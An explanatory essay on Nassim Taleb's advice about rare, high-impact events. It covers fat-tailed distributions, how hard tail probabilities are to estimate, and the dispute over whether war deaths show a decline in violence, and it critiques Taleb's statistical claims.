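# Taleb's advice on rare events: limit the damage instead of predicting the event

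## Who Nassim Taleb is and what he advises

Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a Lebanese-American writer on probability who traded options (contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price) for two decades before turning to research. His best-known book, *The Black Swan* (2007), is about rare events with very large effects, such as market crashes, wars and the arrival of the internet. Taleb argues that nobody can accurately estimate how likely such events are or how large they will be. He advises people to stop trying to predict them and instead arrange their affairs so that the bad ones can do them only limited harm.

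### From trading to scholarship

Taleb traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) from December 1984 to January 2005, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb*. He worked for firms including Bankers Trust, UBS and Credit Suisse First Boston, spent time on the floor of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and ran his own firm. In his *Official Research Biography of Nassim Nicholas Taleb*, he counts 650,000 option transactions.

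Taleb dates his conviction about extreme events to September 1985, when five governments agreed at the Plaza Hotel in New York to push down the dollar. Currencies then moved by an amount that the usual models treated as nearly impossible. In the podcast interview *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, he told Walker he had concluded that the rarity of a move hardly matters if the payoff is large enough. He thought options that pay out only in extreme moves were underpriced, so he began to collect them.

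Taleb published his popular books before most of his mathematical work. *Fooled by Randomness* (2001) is about people who mistake luck for skill. *The Black Swan* was followed by *The Bed of Procrustes* (2010), a book of aphorisms, *Antifragile* (2012), on things that gain from disorder, and *Skin in the Game* (2018), on whether people bear the consequences of their own mistakes. Taleb calls the five books the *Incerto*. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) collects a decade or more of his technical papers and commentary. He was a professor of risk engineering at New York University from 2008 until he retired in 2022. He has also advised Universa, a hedge fund that protects clients against crashes, though he describes his role there since 2010 as totally passive.

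### Mediocristan and Extremistan

Taleb's argument depends on a difference between two kinds of quantity, and explaining it requires a few statistical terms. A distribution describes which values a quantity can take and how often it takes each one. For example, most men are between 160 and 190 centimetres tall, and very few are taller than 210. The mean is the average, the total divided by the number of cases. Variance measures how widely the values scatter, and is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and is in the same units as the quantity. The tails are the far ends of the distribution, where the rare values lie.

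In the *Financial Times* article *A focus on the exceptions that prove the rule*, Taleb and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot imagine 1,000 people, picked at random, in a stadium, and then add the heaviest person anyone can think of. If that person weighs 300 kilograms and the others average 80, the mean rises from 80 to 80.2 kilograms, and the newcomer makes up less than half a percent of the total weight.

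Mandelbrot and Taleb then add the richest person instead, Bill Gates, with about $80 billion. If the others own $80,000 each on average, adding him raises the mean from $80,000 to about $80 million, which describes neither Gates nor the others. Gates alone holds 99.9 percent of the total wealth. The standard deviation, about $2.5 billion, is no more useful as a description. Mandelbrot and Taleb estimate that for one person's weight to matter as much, that person would have to weigh 30 million kilograms.

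Taleb names the two domains Mediocristan and Extremistan. Quantities in Mediocristan, such as height, weight or calories eaten, are thin-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur but are too small to change the total much. Quantities in Extremistan, such as wealth, book sales or war deaths, are fat-tailed, and a few extreme values can make up most of the total. Fat tails make extreme events more consequential, and Taleb says it is a common misreading to think they make them more frequent. Between extreme events, the fat-tailed world can look calmer than the thin-tailed one.

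Mandelbrot made this division before Taleb did. Known for his work on fractals (shapes that look alike at every scale), he spoke of mild and wild randomness. Scientific American's *Benoit Mandelbrot and the wildness of financial markets* describes a 2009 lecture in which he used the roulette wheel as an example of mild randomness, because each spin is random but the results average out over time. Under wild randomness, the results don't average out, and single freak events matter. He showed his audience a graph of the American stock market since 1985, then the same graph without its wildest swings, and the two looked completely different. He and Taleb had made the same point in their newspaper article, which said that ten trading days accounted for 63 percent of the market's returns over fifty years.

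Taleb added that people who do not know which domain they are in should assume Extremistan. He told Walker that one large surprise is enough to refute an assumption of thin tails, whereas fat tails can produce both the surprise and the long quiet stretch before it. Only knowledge from outside the data can justify assuming thin tails. Biology, for example, rules out a person five kilometres tall, but nothing comparable limits a price. The rule is sensible as caution but more awkward as science, since an assumption that no quiet period can contradict is very hard to test.

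### What counts as a Black Swan

In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb gives a Black Swan three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to it. It has an extreme effect, and people explain it afterwards as though they could have seen it coming. His examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the fall of the Soviet Union and the spread of the internet, so a Black Swan can be welcome. The name comes from the Old World belief that all swans were white, which lasted until Europeans reached Australia. Philosophers have long used the bird to show that a single observation can overturn a general rule. Taleb is more interested in how much of history such exceptions account for than in whether they are possible.

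His usual illustration is a turkey. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), an essay for the website Edge, people feed a turkey every day for 1,000 days. Each meal adds to its evidence that people care about its welfare, so its statistical confidence is highest on day 1,000. They slaughter it on day 1,001. Taleb compares the turkey to a friend who bought a package of subprime loans, which are mortgages to borrowers with poor credit, because thirty years of history showed that the trade was safe.

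The butcher is not surprised. Taleb stresses that whether something is a Black Swan depends on the observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. So nobody can list Black Swans for everyone, and a person can turn one into an ordinary event by learning more.

The turkey story is famous, but it is limited as evidence. The butcher knew what was coming, so a better-informed turkey could have found out. Terrorist attacks are similar because the attackers know their plans, but no one plans an earthquake. Taleb warns in the prologue that a run of anecdotes picked to fit a story is not evidence. The turkey's case does illustrate how confidence and danger can grow together when the record contains only good days.

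The economists Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, object that Taleb's definition of a Black Swan combines rare events with unpredictable ones. People can call an event rare only if they already know that it happens, and an event that nobody has conceived of has no known frequency. Barth and Schreft reserve the term for "unknown unknowns" outside human experience, and they drop the idea that whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer. They prefer this definition because policymakers who think of a Black Swan as unknowable will build a financial system that can withstand shocks. Policymakers who think of it as a hundred-year storm will spend money on better prediction instead.

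Taleb would resist the change, since he sees the whole difficulty as incomplete information, with some people having more of it than others. Barth and Schreft class the COVID-19 pandemic as a Black Swan, whereas Taleb called it a white one because a great pandemic was certain to come sooner or later. The new definition still depends partly on the observer, because it replaces the individual's understanding with that of a whole society, and people can disagree about what a society commonly understood. Both sides nevertheless advise building resilience.

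Both rest on a distinction that Frank Knight, an economist at the University of Chicago, drew in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He separated risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from true uncertainty, where they cannot. *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010) illustrates risk with the odds at a roulette table and uncertainty with the chance of peace in the Middle East within five years. Knight wanted to explain why some firms keep earning large profits when competition should erode them. He argued that they take on uncertainty, which rivals cannot easily price.

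Taleb agrees with Knight that many probabilities can't be measured, and thinks that measurable ones, like those in roulette, are rare outside casinos and classrooms. But Knight seems to have assumed that people know what might happen, whereas a Black Swan can be something nobody had thought of. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) argue that scholars of uncertainty have relatively neglected such possibilities, and they link Taleb's idea to Donald Rumsfeld's remarks on unknown unknowns. Taleb also goes further than Knight by considering how the event would affect the person concerned. An investor who has borrowed heavily can lose everything by being slightly wrong, while one without debts can survive a much larger error.

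### The advice, and the crisis that made it famous

Taleb's advice follows from that last thought. He put it most plainly in a talk to insurance executives, which the trade magazine Carrier Management (2015) reported. He told them they could approach risk by "trying to understand the dynamics of the world", which he called interesting but unlikely to get anyone very far, or they could "make sure your contract insulates you from it". He added that he would rather have ten lawyers for every statistician, though he counts himself as a statistician. For example, an insurer that writes a maximum payment into a policy limits its loss on that policy without needing to know how strong the next hurricane will be.

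Taleb still sees a use for statistics. He told the same audience that predictive models work beautifully in Mediocristan, which includes much of ordinary insurance. He also recommends as much exposure to surprise as possible in fields such as scientific research, where a failed attempt does little damage and a success can bring enormous benefits.

Bank losses brought Taleb's advice to a wide public. *The Fourth Quadrant* is dated September 14, 2008, the day before the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. In it, Taleb estimated that the banking system had so far lost over $1 trillion, more than banks had earned in their entire history. He compared the bankers to turkeys because, in his view, they had judged risk by calm years and taken on more of it as the calm continued.

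In 2006, Taleb wrote that Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, seemed to be sitting on a barrel of dynamite while its scientists considered the dangerous events unlikely. The government took the company over in September 2008. Taleb had judged that Fannie Mae could not withstand a shock, without predicting that house prices would fall. He wants people to make this kind of judgment instead of forecasts. In 2009, Congress invited him to testify on value at risk, the banks' standard estimate of how much they might lose on a bad day. He admitted that the crisis had made people much more receptive to his ideas. But it was a single episode, so it doesn't show how many similar warnings come to nothing.

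### Three claims in one

The advice bundles together three claims, and a reader can accept one without the others.

One of Taleb's claims is that nobody can estimate the probability of rare events well, at least where tails are fat. By his rough count, it takes about 3,000 days of records to judge the frequency of something that happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 days, or 41 years, for something that happens once in 5,000. Even these figures assume that the future resembles the past. This is a claim about statistics, and good forecasting records could in principle be evidence against it.

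Taleb also argues that people can change their exposure more easily than they can improve their knowledge. His everyday examples are persuasive. People who suspect that water is poisonous can avoid it without proof. Contracts can limit exposure in much the same way, but they can't limit an epidemic, and a party that protects itself may leave the loss with someone else. Barth and Schreft add that markets cannot price an event that no one has thought of, and that each firm invests too little in resilience because the benefit depends partly on what other firms do. For anything as interconnected as a banking system, changing the exposure may be a difficult job that falls to governments.

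The remaining claim is that the protection is worth the burdens it imposes, which Taleb acknowledges. In the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he imagines a legislator whose law requires a locked, bulletproof door on every cockpit from September 10, 2001. The law would have prevented the attacks, but it would also have burdened struggling airlines, irritated pilots and looked like a waste because nothing would have happened. Taleb tells the story to show how little thanks people get for preventing disasters.

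The example also raises a difficulty for Taleb. A pointless safety rule looks the same as a good one, since it too costs money and nothing happens. To tell them apart beforehand, the legislator would need to estimate roughly how likely hijackers were to try and how much harm they could do, which Taleb thinks nobody can do. The legislator could manage without that estimate only if the door were cheap, or if the possible loss were so terrible that hardly any estimate would change the decision.

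## What fat tails are and what they do to averages

Taleb's doubts about estimating rare events apply to fat-tailed quantities, for which the chance of a value falls slowly as the value grows. Much of ordinary statistics works well only when that chance falls quickly.

### From the bell curve to the power law

The bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, is the standard example of a thin-tailed distribution. A Gaussian quantity is more than two standard deviations above its mean about once in 44 draws, more than four above it once in 31,600, and more than eight above it once in 1.6 quadrillion. Each additional standard deviation cuts the chance by a larger factor than the one before, so values more than a few standard deviations above the mean almost never occur.

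Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a large value x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent, so each doubling of x divides the chance by 2^α. Taleb gives an example in his 2020 book, in which one person in 62.5 has more than $1 million, one in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 has more than $4 million, and one in 4,000 has more than $8 million. Each doubling divides the chance by four, so α is 2. By the same pattern, one person in 64,000 has more than $32 million, even if the sample includes no one that rich. When α is lower, the chance falls more slowly and the tail is fatter.

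Taleb puts the border between Mediocristan and Extremistan at the subexponential class, the distributions whose tails fall more slowly than an exponential curve, which falls by the same fraction with every equal step. The class includes power laws and the log-normal distribution, which describes quantities that grow through many random multiplications. A log-normal tail eventually falls faster than any power law, though perhaps only at values beyond any in the data. The log-normal resembles the bell curve when its variance is low and behaves much like a very fat-tailed power law when its variance is high.

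The tail exponent also determines which summary figures exist. The first moment of a quantity is its average, the second moment is the average of its square, and so on. The variance depends on the second moment and skewness (lopsidedness) on the third. Kurtosis depends on the fourth, and grows when a few extremes supply most of the variation.

Dividing the tail of a power law into bands, each running from some value to twice that value, shows when the mean is finite. Each band is 2^α times less likely than the one before, but its values are twice as large, so it adds 2^(1−α) times as much to the mean. If α is above 1, the contributions shrink and add up to a finite total. If α is 1, every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. For the moment of order p, the factor is 2^(p−α), so the moment is finite only if p is less than α.

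When α is above 3, the mean, variance and skewness all exist, though kurtosis needs an α above 4. Between 2 and 3, only the mean and variance exist. Between 1 and 2, there is a mean and an average distance from the mean, but no variance, so a standard deviation computed from the data does not estimate anything. At or below 1, there is no mean either. Taleb calls this last group "Fuhgetaboudit", and he and Pasquale Cirillo put deaths from epidemics in it.

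Taleb's point is that a sample's variance may look stable for years as data accumulate, until one observation makes it jump to a new level. This can happen even though every sample has a finite average and no war can kill more people than are alive.

### Many moderate values or one huge one

If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, most likely both are about 2.05 metres tall. But if two people have a combined fortune of $36 million, Taleb says, one of them probably has about $35,999,000 and the other about $1,000.

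If heights are Gaussian, the chance that one person is more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135, and the chance that two people chosen independently both are is about 1.8 in a million. The chance that one person is more than six standard deviations above the mean is about one in a billion. Finding two people above three standard deviations is therefore about 1,800 times more likely than finding one above six.

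Under a power law, by contrast, one extreme draw is more likely than two large ones. Suppose α is 2 and one draw in 1,000 exceeds a given threshold. Two draws both exceed it once in a million tries, while a single draw exceeds double the threshold once in 4,000, which is 250 times as often. For every subexponential distribution, the chance that a sum exceeds a very high level is nearly the same as the chance that its largest term alone exceeds it. Taleb calls this the catastrophe principle. One event can therefore produce a ruinous total in Extremistan, while in Mediocristan it takes a long run of bad luck, which gives people some time to react.

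### Why averages settle slowly

A single huge value can dominate an average as easily as it dominates a total. The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of a growing sample approaches the true mean, if one exists, but it doesn't specify how quickly. For a Gaussian quantity, the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data.

Sums of power-law quantities with α below 2 tend towards stable distributions, and the error in the sample average is inversely proportional to the sample size raised to the power 1 − 1/α. When α is 9/8, that power is 1/9, so halving the error takes 512 times as much data.

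Taleb's book has a table of how many observations from a symmetric stable distribution are needed to match the precision of 30 Gaussian ones. The number is 75 at an α of 7/4, 567 at 3/2, 574,634 at 5/4, and 6.09 trillion at 9/8 (in the text he loosely gives 10^11). The last figure is so large in good part because he gives both distributions the same scale parameter, which sets the width of the curve, so the fat-tailed one starts with an average deviation nearly five times the Gaussian's. If both start with the same average deviation, the requirement drops to about 4.4 million, which is still far more than a few decades of annual figures can provide.

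For the Pareto distribution, a pure power law that starts at some minimum L, the share of values below the mean is easy to calculate. The chance of exceeding x is (L/x)^α, and the mean is Lα/(α−1). Substituting the mean for x gives the chance of exceeding it, ((α−1)/α)^α, so the share of values below the mean is 1 − ((α−1)/α)^α. At an α of 1.13, which Taleb associates with the popular rule that 20 percent of the people own 80 percent of the land, the mean is 8.7 times the minimum and about 91 percent of the values lie below it.

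In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) proposed a measure of how well averaging works, called kappa. Kappa is 0 for the Gaussian and approaches 1 as averaging stops helping. The last column below uses his kappa values for the Pareto distribution to show the typical error in the mean of 30 draws, as a percentage of the typical deviation of a single draw.

| Tail exponent α | Mean, as a multiple of the minimum | Share of values below the mean | Error left after averaging 30 draws |
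|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5 | 87% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 81% | 41% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 70% | 25% |
| Gaussian | no minimum | 50% | 18% |

Fat tails greatly increase the number of observations needed for a reliable average when α is near 1, but the increase is fairly modest at 3. Taleb writes that a Pareto distribution with an α of 3 needs 543 observations to match 30 Gaussian ones, but his own kappa values imply that 60 or 70 would be enough. His most dramatic numbers all come from exponents close to 1, so how well they apply to a real quantity depends heavily on its exponent.

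### The shadow mean

In a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.13, only about one draw in 2,500 is more than 1,000 times the minimum, yet those draws account for 41 percent of the mean. About two-thirds of samples of 1,000 draws contain none of them. The average of such a sample will usually be far below the true mean, and nothing in the data will look wrong.

Taleb calls the true mean, including the extremes that have not yet happened, the shadow mean. He uses the observations to estimate α and then calculates the mean from a formula, instead of averaging the observations directly. This way, the shape of the observed tail is used to account for the extremes that nobody has seen. In tests on simulated Pareto samples of 100 and 1,000 values, with an α of 1.2, his estimates were more reliable than the plain averages. However, the simulated data followed the power law that the method assumes.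 With real data, a statistician has to assume that the power law continues past the largest observation. A small error in α can also change the estimated mean a lot when α is close to 1, because the formula divides by α − 1.

Cirillo and Taleb applied the idea to wars, after rescaling the death tolls to today's population. For conflicts with more than 10,000 deaths, the recorded average was 9.1 million and the shadow mean was 31 million. At every threshold they tried, up to 500,000 deaths, the shadow mean was between 3.3 and 3.8 times the recorded one. On this view, even a complete list of past wars is only a sample of the wars that could have happened. Taleb therefore argues that a peaceful recent decade doesn't show that violence has declined.

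Whether a past average is likely to be too high or too low depends on which tail is fat. A bank's record usually lacks a disaster, so the bank looks more profitable than it is. A biotechnology company can look less profitable than it is, because most of its projects fail and its record may not yet include the rare success that would pay for them.

### No typical disaster

The part of a Pareto distribution above any threshold K is itself a Pareto distribution with K as its minimum. The average of the values beyond K is therefore Kα/(α−1), which is 2K at an α of 2 and 3K at an α of 1.5. Raising the threshold doesn't change the multiple. By contrast, Gaussian values beyond four standard deviations average about 4.2 standard deviations, and the average gets closer to the threshold as the threshold rises.

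When tails are thin, extreme events have a typical size that an engineer can design for. When tails are fat, they have no typical size, so someone can correctly foresee a crisis and still be ruined by how large it is. Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, gives the example of the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which predicted a credit crisis but misjudged its extent and needed a rescue. He makes the same complaint about value at risk. A bank may correctly calculate that it has a 99 percent chance of losing no more than $1 million, yet not know whether it would lose $10 million or $100 million in the remaining 1 percent of cases.

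The paper also contains his main evidence on markets, which is daily prices for share indices, currencies, metals, farm products and interest rates. He mentions 38 variables in the text and 43 in the tables. He pooled them and measured each day's move in mean deviations, or multiples of the average size of a move. Rises of more than 10 mean deviations averaged 13.9, and falls of more than 10 averaged 14.7. If the moves were Gaussian, both averages would be barely above 10.

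Taleb's text gives the average as about 18, which would mean an α of about 2.25. An average of about 14 fits a power law with an α somewhat above 3, where the variance exists. The figures are rough because they rest on 84 rises and 95 falls, many of which probably came from the same few crises.

He then calculated how much of each variable's fourth moment came from its single largest day. In a Gaussian series of 10,000 days, the largest should supply about 0.6 percent. For the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, one day in 56 years supplied 79 percent. That day was almost certainly October 19, 1987, when the index lost about a fifth of its value. For silver, one day in 46 years supplied 94 percent. The largest day supplied more than half in seven of the 43 series and less than a tenth in 19. Even the lowest share, 2 percent for wheat and for 30-year bonds, is about three times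 the Gaussian figure.

This is a harsh test because fourth powers exaggerate large values. Taleb uses it because the fourth moment determines how much the measured variance changes from sample to sample. If one day determines the fourth moment, nobody knows how far to trust the measured variance or the many financial formulas that use it. The test does not show that the variance of share prices is infinite, and with an α above 2 it would be finite.

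Sums of independent quantities with a finite variance eventually become Gaussian, so a defender of the standard methods could reply that daily extremes average out over longer periods. Taleb sees no sign of this in the data, but his table is less clear-cut. The S&P 500's kurtosis falls from 38 for daily moves to 5 for moves over 66 trading days, and that of the Nikkei, a Japanese share index, falls from 53 to 2.9. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Taleb answers that longer periods leave fewer observations, so kurtosis drifts down until the next large shock raises it again. That is plausible, and it also means that a few decades of quarterly moves cannot settle the question.

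### Why fat tails make moderate moves rarer

Fat tails make moderately large moves rarer. A Gaussian quantity is more than one standard deviation above its mean about 16 percent of the time, but market returns are only 7 to 10 percent of the time. Taleb also puts 75 to 95 percent of market moves within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68 percent for the Gaussian.

A few enormous moves account for much of the total variation, so the rest must be small. Taleb compares two weeks with the same average daily move. In one, a price moves by one unit on five days and stays still on two. In the other, it stays still for six days and moves by five units on the seventh.

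Taleb mixes low-variance and high-variance bell curves while keeping the overall variance fixed. Moves smaller than about 0.66 standard deviations become more common, those between 0.66 and 2.13 become rarer, and those beyond 2.13 become more common. His warning that fat tails do not make large deviations more frequent holds for moderate deviations but not for very large ones. A bell curve produces a move of ten standard deviations about once in 10^23 draws. Taleb calculates that a fat-tailed distribution of the same scale with an α of 2 produces one once in 203 draws.

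### How well established the power laws are

It is much easier to show that a quantity has fat tails than to show that it follows a power law. The traditional method, which goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the 1890s, is to plot the data on logarithmic scales and look for a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed how badly this can go. They generated 10,000 values from a known power law with an exponent of 2.5, and straight lines through the histograms gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5. (Their exponent is the tail exponent plus one.)

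Their own test fits a power law to the upper part of the data and then generates artificial data from the fitted law. They reject the law if the artificial data rarely stray as far from it as the real data do. They ran the test on 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, and 17 passed. The seven that failed included the fortunes of the richest Americans in 2003, the intensity of Californian earthquakes and the size of wildfires on federal land.

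Passing the test is weak evidence for a power law, because with 100 observations or fewer the test could not reject one even when the data came from another distribution. Clauset and colleagues therefore compared each power law with other distributions to see which made the observed data more probable. For city populations, war deaths, deaths in terrorist attacks and book sales, a log-normal was as plausible as a power law. The evidence for a power law was truly convincing only for the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. *Scale-free networks are rare (2018)* made the same kind of comparison for networks. In this comparison, a score near zero means that the data do not show which distribution fits better.

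None of this makes the quantities thin-tailed. Clauset and colleagues ruled out the exponential distribution, which lies on the border of the subexponential class, for all but three of their 24 data sets. Wealth failed the power-law test, but the power law still fitted it better than the alternatives. The data sets did not include market prices, but Taleb says he found no thin-tailed security among 40,000, and finance researchers often report an α of about 3. The fat tails are therefore about as certain as anything in the subject, though their exact form is less certain.

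Taleb thinks it matters little in practice whether wealth follows a Pareto or a log-normal distribution, because sample averages converge almost as slowly under a log-normal with a high variance. He is right if the question is whether to trust a sample average. But Clauset and colleagues point out that two curves that agree over all the available data can differ enormously beyond it. The right height for a flood wall depends on events in that region, so the choice of curve can greatly change the answer.

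## Why the chance of a rare event is hard to estimate

Estimates of a rare disaster's probability have to come from past records, a theory, or both. Records contain few rare events, and a small change to a theory's assumptions can produce a very different estimate. For both reasons, Taleb tells people not to trust such probabilities where the size of a loss matters.

### Short records and missing failures

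Taleb's rule of thumb is to use 3,000 days of records for an event that comes once in 1,000 days, which is if anything too few. If the events are independent, 3,000 days will contain three of them on average, but about one such record in 20 will contain none. Records with one or six are not unusual, so two analysts with different 3,000-day records could estimate the frequency at once in 3,000 days and once in 500.

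No record is long enough to estimate the chance of much rarer events, so people have to use theory instead. In August 2007, the *Wall Street Journal* quoted a financial economist who was surprised that markets had gone through a string of events that should happen once in 10,000 years. Taleb remarked that the economist was too young to have observed this frequency, so the figure must have come from a model.

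Records also tend to leave out the worst cases, because institutions that suffer them often do not survive. One of Taleb's examples is IndyMac, an American mortgage lender that made profits for years, then lost more in 2007 than it had earned in any single year, and failed in 2008. Anyone who studies only the surviving banks will miss cases like this. Taleb gives the example in his 2009 paper on the fourth quadrant, which he attached to *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, his testimony to Congress about a new financial research office.

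### Many curves fit the same past

People observe events and have to work back to the probabilities, which Taleb calls the inverse problem. Even a complete record does not determine the distribution, because many different distributions could have produced the same events. Taleb and Avital Pilpel imagined someone who knows the exact process that generates a series of numbers but passes only the numbers to an observer. The observer has to guess the average, the spread and the chance of a large loss, and will always get them somewhat wrong.

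Errors of this kind matter much more outside the range of the data than within it. Suppose a power law starts at 1 and has an α of 2, so that one draw in 1,000 exceeds 31.6. Suppose a second curve matches it exactly up to 31.6 and then falls exponentially, initially at the same rate. A sample of 1,000 draws will contain about one value above 31.6, which is too few to tell the curves apart. But the chance of exceeding 100 is 1 in 10,000 under the power law and about 1 in 76,000 under the second curve. The chance of exceeding 316 is 1 in 100,000 under the power law and 1 in 66 billion under the second curve.

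More complex models make the chance of a rare event even harder to estimate. A bell curve has only two numbers to fit, but a model that adds occasional jumps, each with its own size and probability, can fit almost any past data. Knowing the mechanism can narrow the choice of model. An engineer may know how much water a valley can deliver, for example, but economists seldom know anything so firm about prices.

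### One jump against years of calm

A single observation can also make a tail look much fatter, but it cannot make one look thin. On August 12, 2019, the day after a primary election went badly for Argentina's president, Mauricio Macri, the country's main share index fell by about 38 percent. Taleb compared the market's estimated tail before and after that day and found that it looked much fatter afterward. He likens this asymmetry to the way a criminal can pretend to be honest more easily than an honest person can pretend to be a criminal.

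This difference is strictly one of degree, though Taleb treats it as absolute. Suppose someone starts out believing that a bell curve is a million times more likely to be the right distribution than a fat-tailed one with an α of 2. A move of ten standard deviations comes once in 203 draws from the fat-tailed distribution and once in 10^23 from the bell curve. After a single such move, that person should think the fat-tailed distribution hundreds of trillions of times more likely than the bell curve.

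Calm periods also provide evidence, but it accumulates slowly. The fat-tailed distribution in this example would produce 1,000 draws without such a move only 0.7 percent of the time, so 1,000 calm draws are good evidence against it. They are hardly any evidence against a distribution whose jumps come once in 10,000 draws. A long calm period can therefore rule out particular fat-tailed models, but never those with sufficiently rare jumps.

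### What a small error does in the tail

Someone who knows which family of curves is right still has to estimate its parameters. The table shows how changing only α affects a power law that starts at 1.

| Tail exponent α | Chance of exceeding 100 | Average of the values beyond 100 | What those values add to the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.02 |
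| 2.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 167 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 150 | 0.00015 |

Lowering α from 3 to 2 makes the event 100 times more likely. In his 2009 paper, Taleb reported more than 40,000 estimates of α from samples of economic variables, with an average error of more than 1. If errors of that size are typical, an analyst who estimates α at 3 can't tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in 10,000.

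Some of that spread is probably real, because different variables need not share an exponent. The standard formula for the error, α divided by the square root of the number of observations in the tail, gives 0.3 for 100 tail observations and a true α of 3. That is a much smaller error than Taleb's figure suggests, but the chance of exceeding 100 still varies 16-fold between an α of 2.7 and an α of 3.3.

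Taleb also wrote that a change in α smaller than its average error can multiply the expected shortfall by more than ten. Expected shortfall usually means the average loss once a loss has passed the threshold, and the third column shows this rising by only a third as α falls from 3 to 2. A tenfold rise requires either including how often losses pass the threshold, as the last column does, or letting α fall close to 1. At an α of 1.1, the average loss beyond any threshold is 11 times the threshold.

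The chance of a rare event is hard to estimate even when the distribution has thin tails. Under a bell curve, if the true standard deviation is 10 percent larger than the assumed one, an event placed at two standard deviations is about 1.5 times as likely as estimated, and an event placed at ten is about 6,400 times as likely. Taleb (2010) wrote in *Why Did The Crisis of 2008 Happen?* that small errors can understate the odds of a 12-standard-deviation event by close to a trillion times. That would take a true standard deviation about 27 percent above the assumed one, which is an ordinary error in finance.

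The Gaussian example has little practical importance, because even after the 6,400-fold correction the chance is about 1 in 2 × 10^19, which nobody would insure against. The main danger is that the bell curve is the wrong distribution. When someone reports a ten-standard-deviation event, Taleb advises doubting the model before believing that something so improbable happened.

People who use such numbers often reply that a rough estimate is better than none. Taleb told Congress that a rough estimate can be worse, because people act on a number even when they know it is worthless. He cited an experiment in which German judges rolled dice before sentencing and gave sentences 50 percent longer after a high roll. The experiment shows that numbers sway judgement, but not that people would decide better without them. An insurer who refuses to estimate a risk still has to choose a premium.

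### Past crashes as a guide to later ones

Taleb found that the size of one year's extreme moves in his 43 market series did not indicate the size of the next year's. For each series, he added up the moves beyond 7 percent in one year and compared the total with the following year's. The average size of ordinary moves, by contrast, did predict its next value.

He took this as a reason to distrust stress tests, in which a bank checks whether it could survive a repeat of some past crisis. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for fat tails, because he presented a scatter plot without estimating how strong a relation it could have missed. Both axes are also logarithmic, so the plot cannot show years with no extreme moves. It therefore gives some evidence about how large extremes are when they happen, but little about whether one bad year makes another more likely.

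### Pinker and the long peace

War has become the main test of these ideas, because the record is long and the tail is very fat. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of most kinds has fallen over the centuries, though he admitted that nobody will ever know which century was the worst, according to *Organized violence as a never-ending story?*. Part of his case is the Long Peace, the historian John Gaddis's name for the period since 1945, in which great powers and developed states have almost stopped fighting each other. Taleb replied in an article that the Long Peace is a statistical illusion, and Pinker had answered him by November 2012 (This View of Life, 2012).

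In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker said he had described the past, not forecast the future. He agreed that war deaths follow a fat-tailed distribution, that its parameters are hard to estimate, and that a catastrophic war remains possible. But he thought luck was a poor explanation for seven decades without a war between, for example, France and Germany. He added that states had cut back conscription, spent a smaller share of their income on armies and nearly stopped seizing territory. Scholars had pointed to many of these changes three decades earlier, so he didn't think critics could dismiss them as hindsight.

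Pinker also said that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive, so there is no single answer to whether the world is safer. On this point he and Taleb disagree less than their tone suggests. Pinker's evidence is mostly about how often certain wars happen, while Taleb is mostly concerned with how large one could be.

### Two thousand years of war deaths

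Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled a longer record of 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people. It runs from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the campaign against Islamic State, and includes mass killings by dictators such as Stalin and Mao. They analysed the deaths both as recorded and rescaled to the world population of 2015.

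Death tolls for old wars are very uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for instance, run from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated their analysis 100,000 times with up to a tenth of the larger conflicts removed at random, and also tried different estimates for the same war. The tail stayed extremely fat in more than 99 percent of the runs.

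For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, α was about 0.67, and rescaling lowered it to about 0.63. An α below 1 would mean no finite average, which is impossible because the world's population limits the deaths in any war. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that 7.2 billion deaths, everyone alive in 2015, becomes infinite while all recorded death tolls barely change. They fitted the tail on the stretched scale and converted the result back to get a finite average, the shadow mean.

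In this paper the shadow mean is 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded average, compared with 3.3 to 3.8 times in their other calculations. The size of the correction therefore depends on how one fits the tail.

Their evidence against a decline rests mainly on waiting times. Conflicts with more than 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, with a mean absolute deviation of 114 years, so seventy years without one is unremarkable. Conflicts since 1500 also seemed to occur independently and at a constant rate.

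Cirillo and Taleb write at one point that the data favour neither a structural change nor its absence, but at another they conclude that humanity is as violent as it ever was. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a paper for a Nobel symposium, they call the thesis of a long peace statistically invalid. Only the first conclusion follows from the waiting times, because the record is too short to either confirm or refute a decline.

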